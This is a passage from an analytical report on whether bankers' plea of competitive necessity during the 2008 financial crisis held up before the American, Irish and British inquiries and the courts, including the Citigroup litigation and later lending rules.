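They also wrote that one possible reason for the inflated ratings was too little competition, because government had helped to create an oligopoly of rating agencies. This contrasts with what Moody's told its board, but both accounts could be true, since three protected firms can still compete fiercely for the same few clients.

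Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, was the only commissioner who accepted a form of compulsion. In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) argued that the crisis would not have happened without the American government's housing policy. By his count, this policy had led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all mortgages in the country. He wrote that government requirements "compelled" Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, insured banks and others "to compete" for borrowers on below-average incomes, which drove lending standards down.

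Wallison's argument also changes the remedy. On his account the government already had common rules, and these rules had pushed everyone toward riskier lending.

The argument has serious weaknesses. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replied that similar bubbles formed in commercial property and consumer credit, that countries without such housing policies also had crises, and that the government's share of the mortgage market was falling during the bubble. The commission's majority concluded that the housing goals contributed only marginally to Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's risky purchases. The goals also did not require Citigroup to lend for corporate takeovers.

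Wallison replied that some other countries had larger housing bubbles than the United States but small losses on housing when the bubbles burst. Ireland is an awkward case for his argument. Its banks' worst losses came from lending to property developers rather than from home loans, but the banks still needed a state rescue, and no American housing policy had applied to them.

### Ireland's banks and the pull of Anglo

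The Irish government set up a statutory commission in September 2010 and gave it six months to explain why so many banks and public bodies had acted imprudently between 2003 and January 2009. Its sole member, the Finnish official Peter Nyberg, had worked on Finland's banking crisis in the early 1990s (Oireachtas, 2014). His staff examined six banks and three public authorities, using about 200,000 documents and about 140 interviews. The government's news service, MerrionStreet.ie (2011), announced the report's publication on April 19, 2011.

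Bankers made the plea more directly to Nyberg than to any of the American inquiries. His findings in *Misjudging Risk* (2011), the report of Ireland's Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector, center on Anglo Irish Bank, which grew very fast by lending to a limited number of property developers. Investors, analysts, rating agencies and journalists praised Anglo. As late as 2007, a consultancy presented it as an example to aspire to at a seminar for AIB, its larger competitor. Managers and directors at some other banks said they had feared that if they did not match Anglo's profits, they would lose old customers, professional respect and perhaps their independence.

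The fear of takeover is the best version of the plea in any of these inquiries, because a bank that loses its independence cannot wait for the boom to end. Ireland's two big full-service banks, AIB and Bank of Ireland, believed that a high market value would protect them from takeover. They needed earnings growth to achieve that value, and commercial property lending could grow fast enough to provide it.

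The worry makes sense arithmetically. Suppose two banks each earn €1 billion a year, and investors value the faster-growing one at 15 times earnings and the other at 10 times. The faster-growing bank, worth €15 billion, can offer the other's shareholders €12 billion in its own shares, which is €2 billion more than their bank was worth. If investors then value the combined earnings at 15 times, the merged bank is worth €30 billion and the buyer's original shareholders also gain. For most of the period, Anglo's shares did trade at a higher multiple of earnings than those of the other listed Irish banks.

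Nyberg accepted that these fears had influenced the banks, but thought competitive pressure could not fully explain why so many institutions failed in the same way at once. He preferred to call the banks' behavior herding. Herding can look like ordinary competition, he wrote, but members of a herd do little analysis of their own and assume that others have a clearer view. He found little evidence that the banks had weighed the advantages and risks of copying Anglo.

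A bank under real competitive pressure might judge that joining in would do it less harm than refusing. The Irish banks seem not to have made that comparison. Most of the people Nyberg interviewed said they had seen no major problem, apart from a shortage of cash, until the end of 2007 or even the autumn of 2008. A minority said it was hard to disagree during the boom, and some thought they might have lost their jobs or reputations if they had consistently opposed the strategy. Nyberg found it hard to judge how strong those sanctions would have been.

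He also found differences between the banks. Irish Life and Permanent, mainly a mortgage lender, stayed out of speculative property lending, and home loans still made up 84 percent of its lending in December 2008. Even so, it was among the banks that the state had to guarantee. Staying out was also easier for a mortgage lender than for AIB or Bank of Ireland. EBS, a customer-owned lender, decided in 2005 to lend more to developers because it thought competition in home loans threatened its independence. It capped the amount but carried out the plan badly and still lost heavily.

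Ireland already had a common rule of sorts in official guidelines that limited a bank's lending to any one sector to 200 percent of its own funds, or 250 percent for sectors that shared the same main risk. Four of the six banks exceeded the limits for property and construction, and the regulator knew but did not enforce them. The managers and directors whom the Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland interviewed could not recall any meaningful engagement with the regulator about the safety of their lending, so they had probably not asked it to hold Anglo to the guidelines.

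Nyberg named no individuals because he thought people would speak more freely if they did not have to worry about their public image, and because he did not want to prejudice later investigations. But he insisted that people who make decisions are responsible for them whatever advice they receive, and that responsibility grows with seniority. He wrote that foreign lenders had squeezed the Irish banks' margins and introduced riskier products, but that "there simply was nobody abroad forcing" the Irish to accept such risks. He recommended that banks consider setting themselves hard lending limits that would be difficult to change, which makes sense only if a bank can hold back alone.

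### The Senate and two British inquiries

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by the Democrat Carl Levin and the Republican Tom Coburn, heard Vanasek and Killinger of Washington Mutual and published its report in April 2011. It found that competitive pressure, including the drive for market share, had contributed to the bad ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's issued. But it did not accept such pressure as an excuse for Washington Mutual's executives, concluding that they had turned to high-risk loans because they expected them to be more profitable.

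In December 2011, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, reported on the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the government had rescued in 2008. RBS had led the group that bought the Dutch bank ABN Amro in October 2007, after a contest with Barclays. The regulator criticized RBS for going ahead after examining ABN Amro far too little. RBS faced direct competition, since Barclays was ready to buy the bank if RBS withdrew, but RBS would have lost only an opportunity by withdrawing. Barclays lost the contest and got through the following year without taking capital from the British government.

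The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in April 2013 on HBOS, a bank formed in 2001 from Halifax and Bank of Scotland. HBOS had set out to take business from Britain's four largest banks, so its managers could hardly claim they were only defending their position. The commission put the main responsibility on the former chief executives James Crosby and Andy Hornby and the former chairman Dennis Stevenson. In its final report that June, it complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wanted regulators to assign responsibilities to named individuals, which would make it harder for anyone to blame the group.

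Competitive necessity had only a small place in either British inquiry. The table compares how far each of the inquiries accepted it.

| Inquiry | How the plea reached it | Was competition a cause? | Was it an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (majority) | Interviews, hearings and internal documents | Yes, one of several | No |
| Hennessey and colleagues | Chief executives' testimony | Hardly; rivals gave false comfort | No |
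| Wallison | His own argument about housing policy | Yes, but government created it | Largely, for lenders |
| Federal Reserve's letter to Citigroup | Hardly considered | The bank's own drive for revenue was | No |
| Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland | Bankers who feared falling behind Anglo | Yes, but not sufficient | No |
| US Senate subcommittee | Testimony and internal emails | Yes, for credit ratings | No |
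| Financial Services Authority, on RBS | The contest for ABN Amro | Hardly considered | No |
| Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, on HBOS | Hardly considered | Hardly considered | No |

### Four tests

None of the inquiries set out a formal test for the plea. The four tests below are this report's summary of what their reasoning depended on.

1. Did the firm have a workable alternative?
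2. What did the people who made the decision know about the risk?
3. Did the firm seek a common rule that would have bound its rivals too?
4. Does the plea cover the decisions that did the harm?

The inquiries mostly addressed whether banks had alternatives by pointing to firms that had behaved differently. These firms are good evidence that a bank could refuse, but they show little about what it would lose by refusing. None of the inquiries estimated, for example, how likely a cautious AIB was to lose its independence. The plea is strongest where the harm from refusing is large and nobody has measured it, and an inquiry that only names a more cautious bank has not fully answered it.

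The plea requires bankers to have seen the danger, but having seen it makes their decision look worse. Executives at Countrywide recognized that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and within a year they wrote of a "financial and reputational catastrophe" for the firm itself. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission observed, "But they did not stop." To use the plea, the executives would have to show that losing market share was worse than the catastrophe they expected.

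The test about common rules comes from the two-bank example, in which both banks would welcome a limit on lending. The commission's majority found that the financial industry had played a key part in weakening the rules, and that banks could choose their preferred regulator in "a race to the weakest supervisor". That counts against the industry as a whole, but an individual banker may not have wanted what the industry's lobbyists wanted. The inquiries asked at length why regulators had not acted, but much less often whether any bank had asked them to.

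Under the last test, the plea does not excuse Citigroup's largest losses, because Prince pleaded necessity only for buyout loans. The test also weakens RBS's plea. Rivalry with Barclays may explain why RBS wanted to bid quickly, but RBS could still have walked away when it found how little it could learn about ABN Amro.

### Hindsight and politics

Wallison thought much of the criticism of bank managers was a "hindsight narrative". He argued that people tend to believe things will go on as they are, and that it is easy to condemn managers afterward for missing what now looks obvious. He doubted that any of the hundreds of experts the commission interviewed had been confident enough of a crisis to "put real money behind their judgment".

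The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's own chapter on the boom shows that some of them had. Steve Eisman, a fund manager, bet millions of dollars against mortgage securities. Michael Burry, a doctor turned investor, bought protection on billions of dollars of such securities and the bonds of companies exposed to housing. He told the commission that he thought the catastrophe had been preventable. These examples refute Wallison's strongest claim, but they are a biased sample, because investigators naturally sought out people whose bets had paid off. Anyone who bet against American housing in 2002 and gave up in 2004 had the same worry but lost money.

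Investigators with subpoenas will also find warnings in almost any large company's files, and they will quote those more often than the reassuring memos in the same files. The Federal Reserve's letter is also weakened by hindsight, because the officials who faulted Citigroup's risk management in 2008 had judged it satisfactory during the boom, when they could have examined the same holdings.

A banker who says he saw the danger and had to go on anyway cannot also complain that critics are judging him with hindsight. Prince needs no allowance for hindsight on buyout loans, because he had predicted the end of that boom. He has a decent claim to one on the super-senior layers, since the rating agencies and his regulators were wrong too, but there he cannot say he was forced.

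Political pressure is harder to dismiss. Congress passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010, before the commission had reported on the problems the act was meant to fix. Wallison complained that the commissioners received a list of public hearings in December 2009 but did not meet to discuss the possible causes of the crisis until July 2010. He says they first saw the complete report on December 15, 2010, eight days before they had to vote on it. According to Hennessey and colleagues, six commissioners voted to limit each dissent to nine pages in the published book of about 550 pages.

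These complaints come from the losing side, but they are specific and give reason for caution about how the majority ranked the causes. They cast less doubt on the majority's judgment of chief executives, because three of the four dissenters judged the executives at least as severely. The Senate subcommittee's two leaders also came from different parties. Agreement between political opponents gives some protection against bias, but it is limited here because blaming bankers was popular with voters of both parties.

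Nyberg avoided some of this pressure by naming nobody, but he depended heavily on what people chose to tell him. By 2010 an Irish banker who said he had noticed nothing looked foolish. But to plead competitive necessity, he would have had to admit that he had seen the danger and lent anyway, which risked making him look reckless when other investigations might still follow. Some of the people who told Nyberg they had seen no problem may have felt the competitive pressure Prince described and decided it was safer not to say so.

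## Did the plea count in court?

Citigroup's directors won most of their case in Delaware without needing an excuse. Shareholders sued on November 9, 2007, five days after the bank disclosed its $55 billion of subprime exposure. Because Citigroup was incorporated in Delaware, that state's law governed its directors' duties to the company. Chandler (2009), who headed the state's Court of Chancery, dismissed nearly all the claims before trial in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, assuming that the facts the shareholders alleged were true.

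### What the shareholders alleged

In a derivative suit like this one, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. These shareholders wanted current and former directors and officers to repay Citigroup's subprime losses. They said the directors had ignored obvious warnings in pursuit of short-term profits and had failed to ensure that investors heard about the bank's exposure.

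The shareholders also accused the directors of waste, which in Delaware means exchanging company assets for so little that no sensible businessperson would agree to the deal. Their examples included Prince's departure package, about $645 million in Citigroup share buybacks in early 2007, and the purchase of $2.7 billion of subprime loans from two lenders that year. One of the lenders was Ameriquest, which sold Citigroup loans in September 2007. Prince later testified that he had turned down a deal with Ameriquest, so he was either thinking of a different deal or exaggerating his caution.

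The shareholders' 86-page complaint listed many published warnings. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw signs of a housing bubble in its final stages. A year later Ameriquest announced that it was closing all 229 of its retail offices. Two Bear Stearns hedge funds heavily invested in subprime mortgages went bankrupt in August 2007. The complaint also listed losses at Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch. The shareholders treated trouble at rival firms as a reason for Citigroup to stop, whereas bankers who plead necessity treat their rivals' lending as a reason to continue.

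One popular summary of the case quotes Prince's remark about dancing, but Chandler never mentions it in his opinion. The remark was about buyout loans, which come up in the case only as one write-down in a list of losses, so it would not have helped the shareholders much.

### Why most of the claims failed

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made a business decision honestly, on good information, and in the belief that it was best for the company. Shareholders can overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal interest in the decision or were grossly negligent in how they reached it. Otherwise the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. Directors are not liable even for a decision the judge thinks "stupid" if they reached it rationally and in good faith.

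Chandler applied the rule mainly because a judge who knows how a gamble turned out cannot easily tell a bad decision from bad luck. Suppose 100 banks each take a gamble with a 95 percent chance of earning $1 billion and a 5 percent chance of losing $10 billion. The average gain is $450 million, so the gamble is reasonable for a bank that can survive the loss. About five banks will lose $10 billion, although they made the same decision as the other 95. If the chance of loss were 15 percent, the gamble would lose $650 million on average and be a bad decision. A judge looking at one bank's $10 billion loss cannot tell which kind of gamble the bank took. Several banks lost heavily on super-senior layers, which suggests that they had misjudged the odds, but the same bad luck could also have hit them all.

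Citigroup's certificate of incorporation also protected its directors from paying damages for carelessness, leaving them liable mainly for disloyalty or bad faith. The shareholders had sued without first asking the board to sue. To be excused from that step, they had to give specific facts showing that most of the thirteen directors could not consider such a request fairly, in this case because the directors were likely to be personally liable.

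The shareholders relied on the directors' narrow duty to monitor the company. Directors breach it if they set up no system for reporting problems to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the one they have. Citigroup's board had an audit and risk committee that met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The shareholders did not explain what was wrong with this system, and in effect argued that losses so large proved it had failed. Chandler replied that the duty exists to catch fraud and crime, and that monitoring business risk is "fundamentally different" because banks earn money by taking risks. Two weeks earlier his court had let a suit against AIG executives go ahead, but those shareholders had alleged widespread fraud involving senior managers.

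In a footnote, Chandler asked why directors who were liable for failing to foresee the crash should not also be liable for failing to profit from it. This is a good argument against requiring directors to predict losses, though it is weaker against requiring them to limit risk. Clark had limited Toronto Dominion's risks without claiming to foresee the crash. A court could ask whether a board had capped the bank's potential losses on one kind of asset without asking whether the board foresaw the loss. Chandler would presumably have answered that choosing a cap is also a business judgment.

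Richards, Layton & Finger, the law firm that had defended Citigroup, wrote in *In re Citigroup* (2009) that the court had for the first time acknowledged a duty to oversee business risk, but had made it extraordinarily difficult for shareholders to enforce.

The one claim that survived concerned Prince's pay. In an agreement dated November 4, 2007, the board granted him $68 million, including salary, bonus and shares he had already accumulated, along with an office, an assistant, and a car and driver for up to five years. He promised not to compete with Citigroup or disparage it, and he gave up any claims against it. Chandler could not tell how much of the $68 million was new money or what Prince's promises were worth, so he let the waste claim go ahead, without finding that the package was waste.

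### Why the directors needed no excuse

The directors succeeded, but Chandler neither accepted nor rejected the plea of competitive necessity, because he had no reason to consider it. Directors are allowed to take large business risks, so they didn't need an excuse for doing so. These directors would probably have done just as well if they had said that they wanted to overtake Merrill Lynch.

Delaware law would treat two versions of the plea very differently, however. Suppose Prince had told the court that he thought the buyout loans were a bad bargain but that losing his bankers would have cost Citigroup more. That is a business judgment, and the court would probably have deferred to it if he had made it honestly and on good information.

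Suppose Prince had said that the loans were bad for Citigroup, even allowing for the bankers it would lose by refusing them, but that refusing would have made him look incompetent beside his rivals. He would have been like the banker in the Bank of England model, who damages his bank to protect his reputation. Delaware courts consider it bad faith for directors to act deliberately for a purpose other than the company's interests. But few bankers would admit to that motive, and shareholders would have great trouble proving it.

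### What Citigroup told investors

Citigroup did pay a penalty over its statements about its mortgage holdings. In July 2010 the SEC charged it with misleading investors on four occasions between July 20 and October 15, 2007. Each time, the bank had put these holdings at $13 billion or less, leaving out the super-senior layers and liquidity puts.

The SEC alleged that in April 2007 senior managers had begun gathering figures for possible disclosure. Their internal documents included both missing categories, described as carrying little risk of default. In early September, Crittenden, the chief financial officer, was briefed in detail on the value of the super-senior layers. That month Arthur Tildesley, the head of investor relations, received information that discussed whether leaving out the two categories could mislead people. Both men then helped draft the October 1 announcement.

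Citigroup agreed to pay $75 million, Crittenden $100,000 and Tildesley $80,000, without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC did not charge Prince in this case. The bank's penalty was less than 0.2 percent of the more than $40 billion it had left out, and slightly more than the package it had given Prince.

Competition may help explain the omission. Investors were anxiously comparing banks in the summer of 2007, and a bank that reported over $50 billion of subprime exposure while its rivals gave narrower figures would have looked much worse. But a bank's duty not to mislead its investors does not depend on what other banks tell theirs. Citigroup could also have matched its rivals on every deal and still reported its holdings in full. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that companies that choose to speak must "speak in full and not in half-truths".

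Investors who had bought Citigroup shares sued in federal court in New York over the same omissions. Their complaint ran to 536 pages (Mondaq, 2010). Judge Sidney Stein cut the period it covered from five years to the months from February 2007 to April 2008 and dismissed seven of the 14 individual defendants. He let fraud claims proceed against Citigroup and the other seven, including Prince and Rubin. Chandler had dismissed similar claims in Delaware because the shareholders there had not identified the misleading statements precisely or shown that the directors knew of them.

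In August 2012 Citigroup agreed to pay $590 million to settle the investors' suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Settles Securities Lawsuit for $590M* (2012). It denied wrongdoing and said its existing reserves would cover the cost. When Stein gave final approval, he wrote that the sum was "a fraction of the damages that might have been won at trial", according to Newsday. He also awarded the lawyers $70.8 million of the $97.5 million they had requested, Courthouse News reported, which left about $519 million before other costs. Because the company paid, the cost fell on its 2012 shareholders rather than the people who had prepared the figures.

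### Can a whole industry be careless?

Firms accused of carelessness often answer that they did what everyone else in their business did. The American judge Learned Hand dealt with this defense in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats. Hand recounted that two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia toward New York in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the storm warnings. According to Petersen, in *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the warnings and sheltered in the Delaware harbor.

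Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owner of the two tugs partly liable. Hand accepted that an industry's common practice is usually careful enough, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", a phrase later judges often repeat. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a collection of those later citations, includes Hand's warning that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

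Hand's principle only partly answers the plea of competitive necessity. A tug owner who relies on custom claims that he was careful, since hardly anyone did more, whereas a banker who pleads necessity admits that he was not careful and claims that competition left him no choice.

In 2017, the Second Circuit, Hand's old court, applied his principle to mortgage securities in *Fed. Hous. Fin. Agency v. Nomura Holding Am., Inc*. The Japanese bank Nomura and an American arm of RBS had sold seven of these securities to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac between 2005 and 2007. The sales documents said the loans generally met the lenders' guidelines, but a material number did not. Sellers can escape liability for such a false statement if they took reasonable care, and Nomura and RBS argued that they had, because their checks matched industry practice.

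Nomura and RBS checked the loans poorly. Nomura reviewed about 40 percent of them. For the larger pools, it mostly used a program that picked out risky-looking loans, so its samples did not represent the rest. An audit of 109 loans that had passed found that 36 should have failed or received no grade, and there is no evidence that Nomura changed its procedures. An RBS manager thought the loans in one deal were "crap" and wanted to check a quarter of them, but RBS checked 6 percent. In another deal, outside reviewers failed 33 loans, and RBS overruled them on 30 in little more than an hour.

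The judges called the industry "a textbook example" of a few firms racing to the bottom. They reasoned that competition had pushed standards so low that meeting them was poor evidence of care, whereas bankers who plead necessity treat the same race as a reason to forgive low standards. The judges upheld an order requiring the sellers to take back the securities and refund about $806 million. Fifteen similar cases against other institutions had settled for more than $20 billion.

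According to the law firm Kramer Levin, two banking trade groups had argued in a brief that a trial should have considered evidence that Nomura met industry-wide standards. The Second Circuit agreed that such evidence is usually highly persuasive and that judges should seldom decide the point without a trial. It also found that the sellers had followed industry custom only in some respects, so its criticism of the whole industry was an additional reason for its decision.

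The ruling does not apply to the gambles that ruined Citigroup's shareholders. The judges stressed that Nomura and RBS had not made a wrong forecast, because each loan already either met the guidelines or did not when they sold the securities. Citigroup's decision to keep super-senior layers rested on a forecast, mainly about house prices. Shareholders who sue directors over a forecast also have to prove much more than the ordinary carelessness that was enough in the tug case. None of these suits was about the harm that reckless lending did to outsiders, such as people who lost their jobs in the recession.

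### Blame without penalties

The courts made firms pay for misdescribing risks, but no court in these cases penalized anyone just for taking them. The clearest judgments on the plea came from the American commission, the Irish commission and the Senate subcommittee, none of which could fine anybody. Their conclusions are also less thoroughly tested than a court's. Prince's lawyers attended his interview with the American commission, but they could not call witnesses or challenge its evidence as they could have at a trial.

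Penalties could have changed what a trapped banker did. In the two-bank example, holding back while a rival lends costs a bank 2 more than joining in. If a court charged every bank more than 2 for reckless lending, holding back would become the better choice whatever the rival did, and the penalty would work like a common rule. If the government were expected to absorb 5 of each bank's loss, the penalty would have to exceed 7. An inquiry's criticism would have the same effect only if bankers dreaded it as much as such a penalty. Citigroup paid the SEC and its investors $665 million, less than a tenth of the write-downs it announced on November 4, 2007. That payment was for misleading people, so a bank that made the same loans and described them honestly would have owed none of it. To penalize the lending itself, judges would have to decide which loans had been reckless and which had been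 unlucky, and Chandler thought that was almost impossible in hindsight.

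## Did banks want common rules that would have let them stop together?

Prince asked for a common rule, but late and in private. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had suggested that regulators tighten standards for buyout loans across the industry, since "we were all regulated entities".

The Naked Capitalism post called for evidence of this request, and some was already available in Paulson's memoir, published about two months before the April 2010 hearing. Paulson recalls Prince asking at a dinner in June 2007 whether regulators could do something to stop the banks from taking such risks. Prince may have read the memoir before he testified, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. But Paulson had no obvious reason to invent a detail that helped Prince, so the conversation probably took place.

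### A question over dinner

June 2007 was very late to ask for a common rule, because the terms of buyout loans had been loosening for years. Some loans let a company add interest to its debt instead of paying it right away. Others dropped the usual covenants, the borrower's promises to limit its other debts and keep a minimum amount of cash. By that summer banks had also committed large sums to deals that had not closed, and a new rule would hardly have released them from those commitments. Disagreements among regulators had recently delayed their guidance on risky mortgages by almost a year. A similar delay would have pushed a rule on buyout loans into the middle of 2008, long after investors stopped buying the loans.

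Prince said nothing like this in public. A few weeks after the dinner he told the *Financial Times* that Citigroup was not pulling back. He had a reason to be discreet, since private equity firms were valuable clients and would have resented a banker who campaigned against easy loans. Still, asking a question at a dinner commits a bank to nothing, and the commission's chapter on the boom mentions no follow-up letter or proposal.

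Prince put his question to Paulson, who shared some of his worries but did not supervise the banks and could not have done much on his own. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, a group interview with Paulson and his former colleagues, Paulson calls the regulatory system of the time "balkanized" and "outdated" and says officials relied on persuasion because they had no power to force banks to raise capital. He had already told President Bush in July 2006 that the country was due for a financial crisis, but he was thinking about derivatives and hedge funds and never mentioned mortgages.

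The lenders also answered to different regulators. The group that agreed to finance the private equity firm KKR's purchase of First Data, one of the largest buyouts ever, included Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. Two of these were foreign banking groups and three were American securities firms. In a December 2008 interview with Frontline, Sheila Bair, then head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), said that regulators watched securities firms closely to protect investors, but not to keep the firms sound. All six lenders were regulated, as Prince said, but a rule that covered only American commercial banks could have left most of the other five free to make the loan.

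Even a perfect rule on buyout loans would not have covered the super-senior layers that caused Citigroup's largest losses. Prince said that even the bank's hundreds of risk officers had thought these layers safe, and bankers would not have asked for a common rule against a danger they had not noticed.

### What Citigroup did about rules it disliked

Citigroup had stronger ways to seek a change in the law than asking a question at dinner. *Citigroup*, a history of the company by the law professor Wilmarth, describes how the 1998 merger that created it forced Congress to act. Federal laws from 1933 and 1956 largely kept banks apart from securities firms and insurers, and the merged company would do all three kinds of business. It relied on an exemption that gave a new bank holding company up to five years to sell businesses it could not legally keep. Its leaders hoped Congress would change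 the law before the time ran out.

The chairmen of the two merging companies sounded out the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and President Clinton before they announced the deal. Congress removed the barriers in November 1999. Sandy Weill, Prince's predecessor as chief executive, helped arrange the final compromise. The company also made heavy political contributions at key moments and hired Rubin while Congress was completing the bill.

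Supporters of the merger used a plea about competition to remove a common rule. They argued that American banks had to be able to sell everything because European and Asian banks already could. Prince was general counsel of Travelers when it agreed to the merger, so he had at least been close to a successful campaign to change banking law.

The repeal may not have done much harm. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (Hennessey, 2011), written with two fellow dissenters, concluded that it was not a significant cause of the crisis. But the episode shows how hard Citigroup's leaders worked for a law they wanted. To judge whether a bank or an AI company really wants regulation, it helps to compare what its leaders say with what they spend money and political favors on. The comparison is a little unfair to Prince, because Citigroup's leaders had more than a year to work on the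 1999 law and he had only a few weeks of boom left when he spoke to Paulson. However, he had been chief executive since 2003.

Banks had pushed to loosen another common rule, the international standards on how much capital they must hold, complaining for years that the original standards gave them too little latitude. Regulators then agreed on a version that would let a bank hold less capital if it judged its assets safe using its own models, though no American bank had fully adopted the most advanced form of it before the crisis.

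### The fight over mortgage guidance

In late 2005, at the height of the housing boom, American regulators proposed something close to a common rule on mortgages when they published draft guidance for public comment. Examiners had compared six companies that together made almost half the country's home loans: Bank of America, Citigroup, Countrywide, National City, Washington Mutual and Wells Fargo. Sabeth Siddique, who headed credit risk in the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division, told the commission that the examiners found a very rapid increase in "very risky loans".

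The guidance dealt mainly with loans whose payments started low and rose later. If the rate on a $300,000 loan rises from 3 percent to 7 percent, for example, the monthly interest rises from $750 to $1,750. A lender that limits housing costs to 35 percent of income would require a monthly income of about $2,140 based on the first payment, but $5,000 based on the second. The draft directed lenders to consider the higher payment. It also warned them to be cautious about lending without documents proving the borrower's income.

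Bankers objected immediately. The American Bankers Association said the draft overstated the risk of these mortgages. Other lenders complained that the draft made them assume the worst case and argued that almost any form of documentation could be appropriate. Some said they knew of no evidence that borrowers needed more protection.

The industry's main trade group said the loans were less dangerous than the regulators thought, which fits poorly with the plea of competitive necessity. A banker who made the loans only because competitors did would have said that they were dangerous and that regulators should stop everyone from making them. Some banks may privately have welcomed the draft, since trade groups have to speak for members who disagree, but the commission does not report that any bank argued for a stronger one.

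Banks did have one good reason to oppose the guidance. Many of the riskiest lenders were independent mortgage companies that the banking agencies did not supervise, so the guidance would not have applied to them. Susan Bies, a Federal Reserve governor, told the commission that officials worried about creating an "unlevel playing field" if they tightened rules only for the lenders they regulated.

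| Who the rule covers | Result for the bank | Result for its rival | Losses on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so both lend | -4 | -4 | 28 |
| Only the bank | -6 | +2 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bank that wants a rule for every bank can sensibly oppose one that covers only itself, since that would leave it 2 worse off than no rule. The public might still prefer the partial rule, because loan losses fall from 28 to 8. But losses fall that far only if the rival cannot or will not take over the bank's customers. If the rival makes all the loans the bank gives up, the rule hurts the bank without protecting the public.

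Bair thought this had already happened in the mortgage market. She said that most of the bad lending took place outside insured banks, and that the banks that joined in did so largely because they were losing market share to lenders "pretty much completely outside the regulatory system". Bair, a bank regulator, was agreeing with the bankers about the pressure they faced, though it may also have suited her to put most of the blame on lenders that the FDIC did not oversee. Hennessey and his fellow dissenters agreed that the unregulated lenders did tremendous damage, but thought it too simplistic to blame the crisis on too little regulation.

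Yet the Federal Reserve itself had the power to set the same mortgage standards for every lender, and the commission's majority later faulted it for not using that power. Bair, who had worked at the Treasury in the early 2000s, recalled that in a joint study in 2000 the Treasury and the housing department had urged the Federal Reserve to use it. Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, had argued for this too. The Federal Reserve eventually used the power under Ben Bernanke, but by then the crisis had started. Bair thought that acting earlier would have helped, though she did not know whether it could have prevented everything.

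Bankers who felt trapped by unregulated competitors could therefore have lobbied for a rule that already had a legal basis and influential supporters. Instead, the objections the commission recorded were meant to weaken the guidance.

### Countrywide changes its regulator

The agencies did not agree with one another either. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings institutions such as Washington Mutual, opposed the guidance and helped delay it for almost a year. Members of Congress told Bies that stronger standards would deny Americans the dream of owning a home. When John Snow, Paulson's predecessor at the Treasury, called the regulators together to discuss poor lending practices, they told him the institutions they supervised had few defaults and plenty of capital. The final guidance, issued in 2006, was not a binding regulation, and examiners enforced it through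 inspections and voluntary agreements.

That December Countrywide applied to switch regulators from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the OTS. The company said publicly that it wanted a single regulator that specialized in housing, which was a plausible reason, but its internal papers included others. A briefing paper from July described the OTS as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve and generally considered less sophisticated. In August Mozilo wrote to his executives that the Federal Reserve was troubled by option ARMs, the mortgages that Wells Fargo refused to make, while the OTS was not. He worried that "the Fed may force us into a decision faster than we would like".

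The OTS had encouraged the move through an outreach campaign, and it approved the application in March. So regulators were also competing, and Countrywide could choose the one least likely to make it stop. A regulator worried about option ARMs would have been an ally if Mozilo had wanted help holding back, but he treated it as a threat to an important source of profit.

Fannie Mae, which had the strongest case for saying it was trapped, also fought hard against restraints. Joshua Bolten, President Bush's chief of staff, said in the Miller Center interview that there was probably no better organized or more effective lobby in Washington than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The administration's attempts to rein them in made no progress in Congress until the crisis was visible. But those restraints would have bound the two companies and not Wall Street, which was taking their customers, so Fannie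 Mae was also in the situation described in the middle row of the table.

### The rule Prince asked for

In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, much like what Prince had suggested. Its best-known passage said that debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization raised concerns in most industries. A private equity firm buying a company that earned $100 million a year could therefore expect trouble finding a bank to lend more than $600 million. In November 2014, the agencies published an FAQ explaining what they expected.

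Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, studied how different kinds of banks, and lenders that were not banks, responded to the guidance and the agencies' later explanation of it. Macroprudential policies aim to make the whole financial system safer, not just one bank. The guidance mainly affected the large banks that supervisors watched most closely, and only once the agencies had explained it, nearly 20 months after issuing it.

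The banks' retreat shows that regulators can get large banks to hold back from leveraged lending together, which Prince said they could not do alone. The lending then moved to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues did not find that these lenders had laxer standards than banks, so the loans did not necessarily get worse. But the move supports the claim that if banks won't make a loan, somebody else will.

They also found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing business. Some of the risk that left the banks thus came back as loans to the firms that had taken it, which is the "revolving door" of the paper's title. Suppose a fund makes a $100 million buyout loan with $40 million from its investors and $60 million borrowed from a bank. If the loan loses $30 million, the investors bear all of it. If it loses $50 million, the investors lose their $40 million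 and the bank loses $10 million. Lending to the fund is therefore safer for the bank than making the buyout loan itself, but the bank is still exposed to large losses on that loan.

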